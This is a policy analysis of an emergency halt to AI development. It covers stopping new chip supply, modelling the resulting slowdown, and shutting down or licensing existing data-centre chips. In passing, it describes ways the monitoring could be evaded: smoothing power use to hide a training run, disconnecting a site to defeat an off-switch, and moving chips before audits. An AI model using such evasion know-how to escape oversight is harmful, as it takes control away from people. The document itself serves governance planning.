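If Anyone Builds It argues that stopping the production of new AI chips would be "simple" and would need only light monitoring of a few key suppliers. That is probably true of the physical part, which would take only a few letters from the right governments to a few companies.

Export licences, the usual tool for restricting chip supply, are mostly unsuited to halting frontier development. Governments have used them to keep chips and chipmaking machines out of China, while American data centres, where companies do most frontier development, have kept buying. To halt development everywhere, the US government would have to stop Nvidia and the other chip designers from selling to domestic customers as well, or from placing orders with TSMC at all. Blocking those orders would not require Taiwan's consent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al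 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas alongside export controls. The quotas would let governments reduce supply gradually.

Withdrawing maintenance may be a way to disrupt machines that a country already owns. In April 2024 the US was already pressing the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment in China, according to Fortune (2024). The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would cut off servicing, spare parts and software for the hundreds of DUV machines in China. The Economist reported that the bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules, after which ASML would have to obey American controls or face heavy fines.

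ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks cutting off maintenance wouldn't stop the company's machines in China. In November 2026 he said that if ASML left, somebody else would immediately start servicing them under another brand (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He added that this had already happened with other companies' equipment, and that the factories were still running. Fouquet has a strong reason to say so, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. His claim is still plausible for DUV, which is decades old and understood by many engineers. It's much less plausible for EUV, where ASML has no competitors and the machines need constant attention. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could even disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. A maintenance ban would therefore probably work best on TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the companies least likely to defy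 an order anyway.

Getting governments to agree to a cutoff can take years. More than two and a half years after the American request about servicing, the Dutch government was still resisting. In November 2026 its trade minister told parliament that the government opposed the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders and was working with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop the bill, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media that cites Bloomberg and Reuters. An emergency request to cut off everyone might get a faster answer than a request to cut off one rival, but refusal might also be more likely, because ASML would lose nearly all its business.

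A long argument also gives buyers time to stockpile. Chhabra complained that earlier controls on chip-making equipment came too slowly to prevent this. If governments openly discussed a circuit breaker for a year, an AI company that expected a cut would buy chips as fast as it could. This is a good reason to settle the legal details in advance and then act without much notice.

ASML also objects that controls push China to replace the company's products sooner. Its finance chief made this argument about the MATCH Act in October, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). How much this matters for a circuit breaker depends on how long the halt lasts. A Chinese EUV machine in 2036 instead of 2039 would matter a great deal to a permanent halt, but hardly at all to one meant to last two years.

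### What real interruptions showed

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Shipments stopped at once. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and said it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended on 27 April. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy. The charge gives a rough idea of how much stock and committed supply there is at any time. It was about as large as the previous ten weeks of sales, and the chips would have sold for more, because Nvidia counted them at cost. If the government had instead stopped production but let finished chips through, China would have kept receiving H20s for months.

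The H20 order also showed how easily a government can reverse such a cut. By July 2025 the US had said it would grant the licences after all. Deliveries to China were interrupted again in November 2026, when Nvidia halted server shipments, according to *China-Exporte* (Schilling, 2026).

The Nexperia dispute moved almost as fast. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes very simple chips, which cost a few cents each and go into nearly every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important company decisions. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its products. Honda stopped a car factory in Mexico on 28 October, less than four weeks after the ban, though neither government had wanted this. China began to allow exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

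China's rare-earth controls took somewhat longer to cause damage. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. In October China announced wider rules, under which it would review sales of rare earths for making advanced chips case by case. It later suspended these rules for a year as part of a truce with the US. China can therefore disrupt the chip supply chain too. If other countries imposed a chip halt on it without its agreement, it would probably respond by restricting rare earths, which would affect both ASML and TSMC.

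Some interruptions to the supply chain don't affect chip production. In September 2024 a hurricane flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supplies most of the very pure quartz used in making silicon wafers. The mines closed for about two weeks, and chip factories kept running on the quartz they had. A cut close to the raw materials has to last a long time before it affects data centres, and someone usually finds a substitute before then.

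### Phones, cars and medical devices

TSMC uses its most advanced production lines for phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips, so a government that closed those lines would stop production of new iPhones too. Closing all of TSMC would also badly hurt makers of cars, medical equipment and industrial machinery, who mostly use older kinds of chip. During the 2021 shortage, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles that year, and ResMed, which makes breathing machines, had to tell patients to wait. That shortage arose because demand shifted and buyers ordered too little and then too much, without anyone deliberately closing factories.

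Cutting the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging would mostly affect AI chips, which use most of the output of both. Phones and cars need neither. Cutting lithography would be much less selective, because an EUV machine prints phone chips and AI chips in the same way. TSMC could also stop making Nvidia's AI chips and keep making Apple's phone chips, since it knows whose design it is printing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says inspectors could feasibly check that any chips still being made were of other kinds.

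The boundary would soon blur, because gaming graphics cards can also run AI, though less efficiently and without HBM. If they became the best chips legally available, AI companies would buy them by the million and designers would improve them for AI. Regulators would need to set a performance limit and keep adjusting it, as the US has had to do with its export rules for China.

A selective halt might help other industries at first. AI demand has left the world short of advanced chips and ordinary memory. Counterpoint Research found that the DRAM market was almost five times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, in large part because prices rose. Makers of televisions, PCs and notebooks were buying chips ahead of need, which made some older types scarce as well, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). If memory makers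 could no longer sell HBM, they would switch some of that capacity back to ordinary memory, and phones and laptops would get cheaper. The halt would be unwelcome to shareholders of Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix, and to the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies now depend heavily on AI exports.

### The danger around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips there, so any plan that relies on stopping TSMC involves a dispute that could lead to war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

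A halt could raise the risk of war. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will defend Taiwan, and China will hesitate to attack it, because they all need its chips. Years without AI chip production would weaken that shield. China might also see a sudden American order for TSMC to stop production as preparation for a conflict, particularly if the US had already pulled ahead in data centres and now wanted to lock in its lead. If TSMC laid off engineers or left factories idle, China could also try to gain from the halt without a war, by hiring the engineers.

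The risk of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan depends a great deal on who is cut off. China already can't buy the best chips that TSMC makes. If the US kept those chips flowing to American companies and tightened the controls on China, China would fall further behind and have a stronger motive to blockade Taiwan and stop TSMC's production. If TSMC stopped making AI chips for everyone, the US would lose far more than China, and China would have little reason to interfere because the halt would narrow the gap between them. A halt for everyone is therefore safer for Taiwan, but it is much harder to persuade the US government to accept.

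A blockade of Taiwan would act as a circuit breaker, but a terrible one. It would immediately stop exports of finished chips and servers, including chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and nobody could end it by signing a licence. Planners should at least try not to make a blockade more likely. The US can restrict Nvidia's orders and sales, and South Korea can restrict deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without either instructing Taiwan. Together they could stop the supply of most new AI chips within about three months if stocks of HBM are small, and TSMC could keep its factories open for other customers.

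## How much would AI progress slow if no new AI chips were made?

If the supply of new AI chips stopped, AI progress would probably continue at roughly half its usual speed. Companies would still have the chips already in data centres, and they would keep finding ways to get more out of them. The slowdown could be much larger or smaller, mainly because nobody knows how much researchers need more chips to find better methods.

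### What would keep running

The research group Epoch AI keeps the best count of the stock of AI chips in its *AI Chip Sales* database. It measures the stock in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that does twice as many operations a second as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were probably running about 16 million of them, since installation takes around three months. The stock had tripled in a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold, which suggests a total of 50–60 million by the end of 2026.

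Most of these chips are nearly new, because when a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Chips fail slowly. Meta found an annual failure rate of 9% while working on its Llama model, according to SpaceDaily. At that rate, with no repairs or spares, a company would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher failure rate for the H100, one failure per 50,000 hours, or roughly one chip in six each year. But that rate is for failures that interrupt a training run, and technicians can repair some of those chips.

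Some investors expect AI chips to stay useful for only two or three years, partly because newer chips make old ones hard to sell or rent out. If chip production stopped, no newer chips would arrive, so owners would have a strong reason to keep the old ones running, and they seem able to. The blogger Sean Goedecke noted that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

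### How the slowdown adds up

AI improves because companies use more hardware and because they find better methods, such as more efficient training recipes and better data. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute next year = effective compute this year × g × a

Here g is the factor by which hardware grows in a year, and a is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same result. If chip supply stops completely, g will be about 1 once the last chips in production have arrived, or 0.9 if a tenth of the chips fail each year.

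Suppose that g and a are both 3. Effective compute then grows 9-fold a year normally and 3-fold a year under the stop. Over three years, the stop allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold growth, which would otherwise take a year and a half, so progress runs at half speed.

Counting progress in multiples makes sense because each multiplication of effective compute has so far brought a roughly equal step in ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that works out at about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, for every tenfold increase. More generally:

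speed under the stop ÷ normal speed = log a ÷ (log g + log a)

The true values of g and a are uncertain. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.6- to 3-fold a year, but OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025. Estimates of a vary more. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of 2.5 for pre-training at frontier scale, 3 for pre-training in general, and 3.5 and 10 for the whole process of making a model. The table shows how much normal progress a three-year stop would allow in each case.

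| Yearly gain from methods (a) | If hardware normally grows 2.6-fold | If hardware normally grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3.5 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |

Stopping the production of new AI chips would therefore slow progress by between 30% and 60%. A more exact estimate is hard because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and nobody can work out how efficient a method is without knowing how much compute it used. The higher estimates of *a* imply that hardware contributes less to progress than people assumed, so a chip embargo would do less to slow it.

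### Moving chips to bigger training runs

The calculation assumes that companies would keep dividing their chips between tasks as they do now, but they probably wouldn't if the supply of new chips stopped. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share for final runs was also low at the Chinese company Z.ai (12%) and its rival MiniMax (23%).

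Together, the two figures mean that final runs take about 5% of a company's compute, experiments and other research 45%, and customers 50%. If the company can't get more chips but keeps tripling the size of its final runs every year, those runs will need 15% of its chips after one year and 45% after two. If it also protects its research, only 10% is left for customers after two years. In the third year, the final runs would need 135% of the chips, which is impossible. A company could therefore keep its largest runs growing at the same rate for about two years after a supply stop, but it would have to give up most of its customer service.

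Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen at least 9-fold a year, though newer chips account for part of this. A company could therefore serve today's customers with far fewer chips if those customers were content with today's models. But they would probably want better ones, and the company would also give up the revenue growth that its investors are paying for.

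The richest companies could also take over chips from everyone else. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Smaller developers, image and voice models, and social media recommendation systems used much of the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI had 15–20% between them. If they could outbid all other users, they could expand about fivefold without new chips, enough for more than a year of growth at their recent pace. Something similar was already happening in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from its competitor xAI. A supply stop would probably hurt universities and small AI companies before the frontier developers it was meant to slow.

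Existing chips are enough for much larger training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 160,000 H100s, or 1% of the chips that were running at the end of 2025, could do that in 90 days at 40% utilization.

But larger final runs may not be the best use of scarce chips. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The company evidently thought it gained more from experiments and post-training.

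### Do better methods need more chips?

The calculation so far assumes that a does not depend on g. If finding better methods takes ever more compute, a supply stop would also slow the discovery of new methods, and the table above overstates progress under a stop.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes an extreme version of this view, in which better methods come only from the compute that companies spend on experiments, and extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. Under the paper's assumptions, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly after about 2028, the paper finds that AI would manage month-long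 tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

A full stop would be much more severe than that slowdown. Suppose that methods gain efficiency at a rate proportional to the compute spent on experiments, and that compute and efficiency both triple each year. If compute were then fixed, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Starting from 1, it would reach 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, instead of 27. Three years of the stop would bring only about eight months of normal progress, counting growth in both compute and efficiency.

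Some of the measured improvement in methods may come from bigger training runs rather than new discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger share of the compute in larger runs, so the savings grew each year as companies scaled up, and they would stop growing if runs did. This evidence relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments and predates the recent shift towards post-training.

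However, a clever researcher can get by with fewer experiments, by choosing them better or testing an idea on a small model and predicting how it will work on a large one. If AI systems become clever researchers, and companies can run millions of them on the chips they already have, methods might still improve quickly.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more companies respond to that change by buying compute instead of hiring, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is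 below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on what they count. With plain compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so AI researchers could do a lot with a fixed stock of chips. If they instead count how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, effectively zero, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest it used roughly nine times as much for research as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little reason to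 think it did.

The second version measures a company's experiments against the size of its largest run. A supply stop freezes both, so the number of full-sized experiments the company can run doesn't have to fall. It falls only if the company makes its final runs bigger. With 45% of its chips on research and 5% on the final run, the company can run nine full-sized experiments. If it triples the final run by using chips that had been serving customers, it can run three, and if it triples the final run again, only one. Moving chips into larger runs would keep one source of progress going but reduce the other, experiments.

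*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, takes a middle position, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research generally. This means 10% more thinking produces about 7% more research effort with the same equipment. The figure is based on labour's share of US research and development spending, about 70%. AI research seems to depend more on equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would suggest a weight nearer 0.3.

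The choice of weight matters a lot once AI systems do all the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a number called the returns to research effort. Above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster, and below 1 progress gradually fades. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9, at which the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way, though fixed hardware might well do so. Multiplying these estimates by Forethought's weight of 0.7 gives 0.8–1.3, and multiplying by a third gives 0.4–0.6. This correction is crude, but it shows that the same evidence can predict either accelerating or fading progress on fixed chips, depending on the weight. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and *Efficiency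 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of automated research, leaves the question of experimental compute to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence. They study what it would take for AI progress to speed up by itself with no growth in staff or compute, which is close to the situation after a supply stop. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. If that is right, methods would improve more and more slowly after a stop in late 2026, but a stop a year or two later might not have that effect.

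AI systems are taking over more of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But it is unclear whether this has made AI improve faster. The American think tank IFP points out that Anthropic's tests show a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no speed-up as of August.

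AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Without new chips, each additional AI system doing research would take computing power from experiments, training or customers. New hardware has been especially useful for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. Stopping the supply of new chips would therefore restrict automated research more than the growth in total compute suggests.

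Stopping the supply of new chips in late 2026 would probably slow progress in methods as well as hardware, though by less than in the eight-month example, because researchers can to some extent get by with fewer or smaller experiments. The case for a chip embargo gets weaker as AI systems take over research. If a government waits for clear signs of recursive self-improvement, stopping new chips might no longer slow that process much, unless the government can also switch off old ones.

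### China under export controls

US export controls have kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies since 2022, so China is the closest we have to a real test. It is a mild test, because Chinese companies' stock of AI chips kept growing. It rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The stock grew about 2.2-fold a year, more slowly than the world's. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

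Chinese developers have done well with the chips they have. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with perhaps a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that the gap in ability between Chinese and American models had stayed roughly steady, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

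That is about what the simple calculation predicts. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year (a g of 4 and an a of 3), a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should trail by about 11 months. The Chinese record is therefore poor evidence that chips don't matter. Tang Jie, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

The number of chips Chinese developers use is also uncertain. The 1.16 million figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. If these amounts are large, Chinese developers have been less efficient than they seem, and the controls have had less effect on supply than the official trade figures suggest.

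Chinese companies have also distilled American models, which means training a weaker model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these might have produced 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training data. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI thinks distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

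Ideas also spread through publications, gossip and staff who change jobs, and knowing that something works saves a follower many failed experiments. This helps to explain why catching up takes so much less compute than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls about 60-fold a year, far more than any of the estimates of *a* for the frontier. The 60-fold figure doesn't belong in the calculation for a worldwide stop, because the leading developers would have nobody to copy.

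Epoch AI doubts that companies with few chips find better methods faster overall, because the transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Scarcity might still make researchers more inventive in some ways, since DeepSeek developed methods that save memory and let reinforcement learning use less compute. If the pattern Epoch AI describes holds, a worldwide supply stop would slow the leaders most, and followers in China and elsewhere would get closer to them by copying their earlier work.

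## Can the chips already in data centres be switched off?

Cutting off the supply of new chips would leave AI companies with the 50–60 million H100-equivalents they already have, so a government that needed to stop AI development quickly would have to act on those. Operators could probably shut down the largest data centres within hours. It is much harder to stop only the dangerous work, or to reach unlisted chips and models.

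### Ordering operators to stop

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX run many of the biggest sites. Another Epoch AI count covers 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, though the sites usually draw 60–80% of their capacity. The smallest use less than 50 megawatts and the largest more than 1,000.

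Shutting down all 86 sites would leave the world with about as much AI compute as it had seven months earlier. The effect on frontier AI would be greater, because frontier developers do much of their training at the largest sites. But even if governments switched off 90% of all AI chips, the rest would match the world's stock in autumn 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

The quickest way to stop a data centre is to have its operator cancel every job, which engineers can do within minutes through the software that assigns work to the chips. Training runs save their progress regularly, so the company usually loses a few hours of work at most, and it can restart almost as easily. Stopping one particular model takes longer because staff must find every job that uses it. OpenAI had this difficulty in July 2026, when it found one more version of a banned model after nine days.

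The company using the chips often doesn't own them. Oracle will own the hardware at five of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project and SoftBank at the other two, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Oracle could therefore switch off those servers even if OpenAI refused to stop or had lost control of its systems. That doesn't mean a government could lawfully order Oracle to do so.

If nobody at the site cooperates, the electricity company can cut the power. That may not be enough, because data centres have batteries and backup generators, and at least three of the Stargate sites will have their own gas plants. The authorities would have to stop the fuel as well, or send people in to throw the switches.

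Cutting power to many sites at once could also damage the grid. In July 2024 a power-line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power together, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list draw roughly ten times that much power, so shutting them down in stages over several hours would be safer.

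A power cut also stops services that have nothing to do with AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* estimates that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of capacity, of which only about 500 megawatts is for AI. The rest is for ordinary cloud services, such as hosting other companies' websites and records. Google could switch off the AI servers alone, which is another reason to prefer ordering the operator to shut them down over cutting the power.

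Even switching off only the AI chips would cut off chatbots, coding tools and every product that depends on them, along with some weather and physics simulations. If the emergency were a cyberattack by AI agents, it might also deprive defenders of the models they use to find intruders. A total shutdown is therefore plausible for days, but a government that wanted a stop lasting months would need to let some work continue.

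### Stopping training while services continue

A ban on large training runs would let people keep using the models they have. An inspector could often recognise pre-training without seeing the code, because a pre-training run links thousands of chips that exchange results every few seconds. Their power use rises and falls together, and the run continues day and night for weeks. Chips running existing models for customers work in small separate groups, and their load depends on when people are awake.

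Barnett and colleagues give a high readiness rating to data-centre controls of this kind, including measuring power and network traffic to classify the work. They give a low readiness rating to software that monitors the work from inside, and such software is probably easier to evade. But operators can also disguise a training run from outside measurements. They already smooth out swings in power use to protect the grid, and could do the same to hide a run.

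The greater difficulty is that newer methods of training look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task a huge number of times before developers adjust its weights. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Automated AI research is also mostly inference, apart from the experiments. An inspector could identify a giant pre-training run with some confidence, but might be unable to tell whether a data centre running inference is serving customers or automating AI research.

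*If Anyone Builds It* says that inspectors need physical access to check what existing chips are doing, though new chips might allow remote checks if designers planned for them. The operator could also disconnect the fast network between racks. This would hinder frontier pre-training, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact, but a rack of 72 chips could still serve even a very large model. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building a similar limit into hardware, so that chips work only in fixed groups. Such a limit would slow reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because the model's attempts at tasks can run separately.

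A legal ban also needs a ceiling on training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often set it at 10^25 FLOP for one training run, about a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, would pass that ceiling in less than three days. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to prevent this, so the site would need continuous monitoring. The ceiling would also have to apply to all the compute that went into a model, or a company could stop just below it and call the next stage a new run.

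The ceiling would have to fall as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. This is sensible, but it means testing models that developers have already built, so the adjustment always comes a little late.

### Controls inside the chips

Inspectors can't monitor every chip, so several proposals would build enforcement into the chips, mainly through location checks, operating licences and off-switches.

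A location check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Checks from several places narrow down where it could be. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and having another machine answer. The check can only alert someone that the chip may have moved, not stop it from running.

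An operating licence does stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. In outline, such a licence works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a way to recognise the regulator's digital signature.
2. The owner asks the regulator for a licence for that chip.
3. The regulator checks the owner and signs a licence for a set period, or for a set amount of computing.
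4. The chip confirms the signature and runs, while a protected clock or counter keeps track of what is left.
5. If the owner has no new licence when the old one expires, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its speed.

The regulator imposes a halt by no longer issuing licences. With an off-switch, the chip instead keeps running until it receives a signed command to stop. An off-switch is faster, but an owner could defeat it by disconnecting the data centre from the internet.

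| Control | If no message reaches the chip | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | It keeps running, and somebody investigates | Technically close; a US bill would allow regulators to require it for exported chips |
| Operating licence | It stops when its licence expires | A proposal, though some of the parts exist |
| Off-switch | It keeps running | Nvidia says its chips have none and should have none |

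Some parts of a licensing system are already in use. Recent AI chips check that their basic software carries the maker's signature, and they can prove their identity to another computer. According to Axios, the think tank believes existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025, giving such controls a low rating that meant no working prototype existed. The disagreement is mostly about which attackers the controls must stop. A licence that would stop an ordinary company from breaking the rules might not stop a government with a laboratory and a few thousand chips to practise on.

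The length of the licence determines how quickly the chips stop in an emergency. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, only about a quarter of the chips will have stopped a week after the regulator stops renewing them. Daily licences would stop every chip within a day, but a day-long failure at the licensing office would also shut down every data centre.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against built-in kill switches, saying they would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can turn off. Days earlier, Chinese officials had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip.

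The risk of a stolen key is a good objection to off-switches, since a thief could disable data centres around the world. It is a weaker objection to licences, because a thief with the licensing key could keep forbidden chips running but couldn't shut down a licensed chip or read its data. An attacker who blocked renewals could do more harm, though owners would have until their licences expired to fix the problem. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would make theft harder. Location checks barely raise the problem, because they don't let anyone stop a chip.

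### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is aimed at chip smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about Foster's account. The company already has monitoring software for data centres, called Fleet Intelligence, and journalists asked about it in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

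The bill's chances improved sharply in December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on 8 December requires businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which matters because a company can rent chips it isn't allowed to buy.

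The measures in the Chip Security Act do not amount to an off-switch. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of location signals. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The basic measures would become compulsory within a year of the law taking effect. Stronger ones might take about four years, and Commerce wouldn't have to require them at all.

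For a circuit breaker, the act's most important limitation is that it covers only exported chips, so the March version wouldn't apply to the 72% of AI compute that ends up in the United States. The act could still be useful preparation, because it would force chip makers to get location checks working. It would also let Commerce keep a record of where every exported chip went, although Rehman points out that this record is optional.

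### How soon most chips could have controls

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a working licence system. The share of the stock with controls is then:

share with controls = 1 − 1 ÷ g^t

Here g is the factor by which the stock grows each year and t is the number of years since that date. This assumes that nobody retires old chips. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips with controls make up half of it after about nine months and 90% after two years and five months. Buyers switch quickly to new models. By January 2026 Nvidia's newest chip, the B300, brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

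The main delay is the wait for the first chips with controls to go on sale. Chip designers typically need two or three years to develop a new generation, so chips with a licence system that requires new hardware would probably not be on sale before 2029. Most of the stock of chips could then have the system in 2030. A location check that needs only new software could be introduced much sooner, even on some existing chips if their owners install it. But if controls applied only to exports, as in the March bill, and the United States kept buying 72% of new chips, the controlled share could never exceed 28%.

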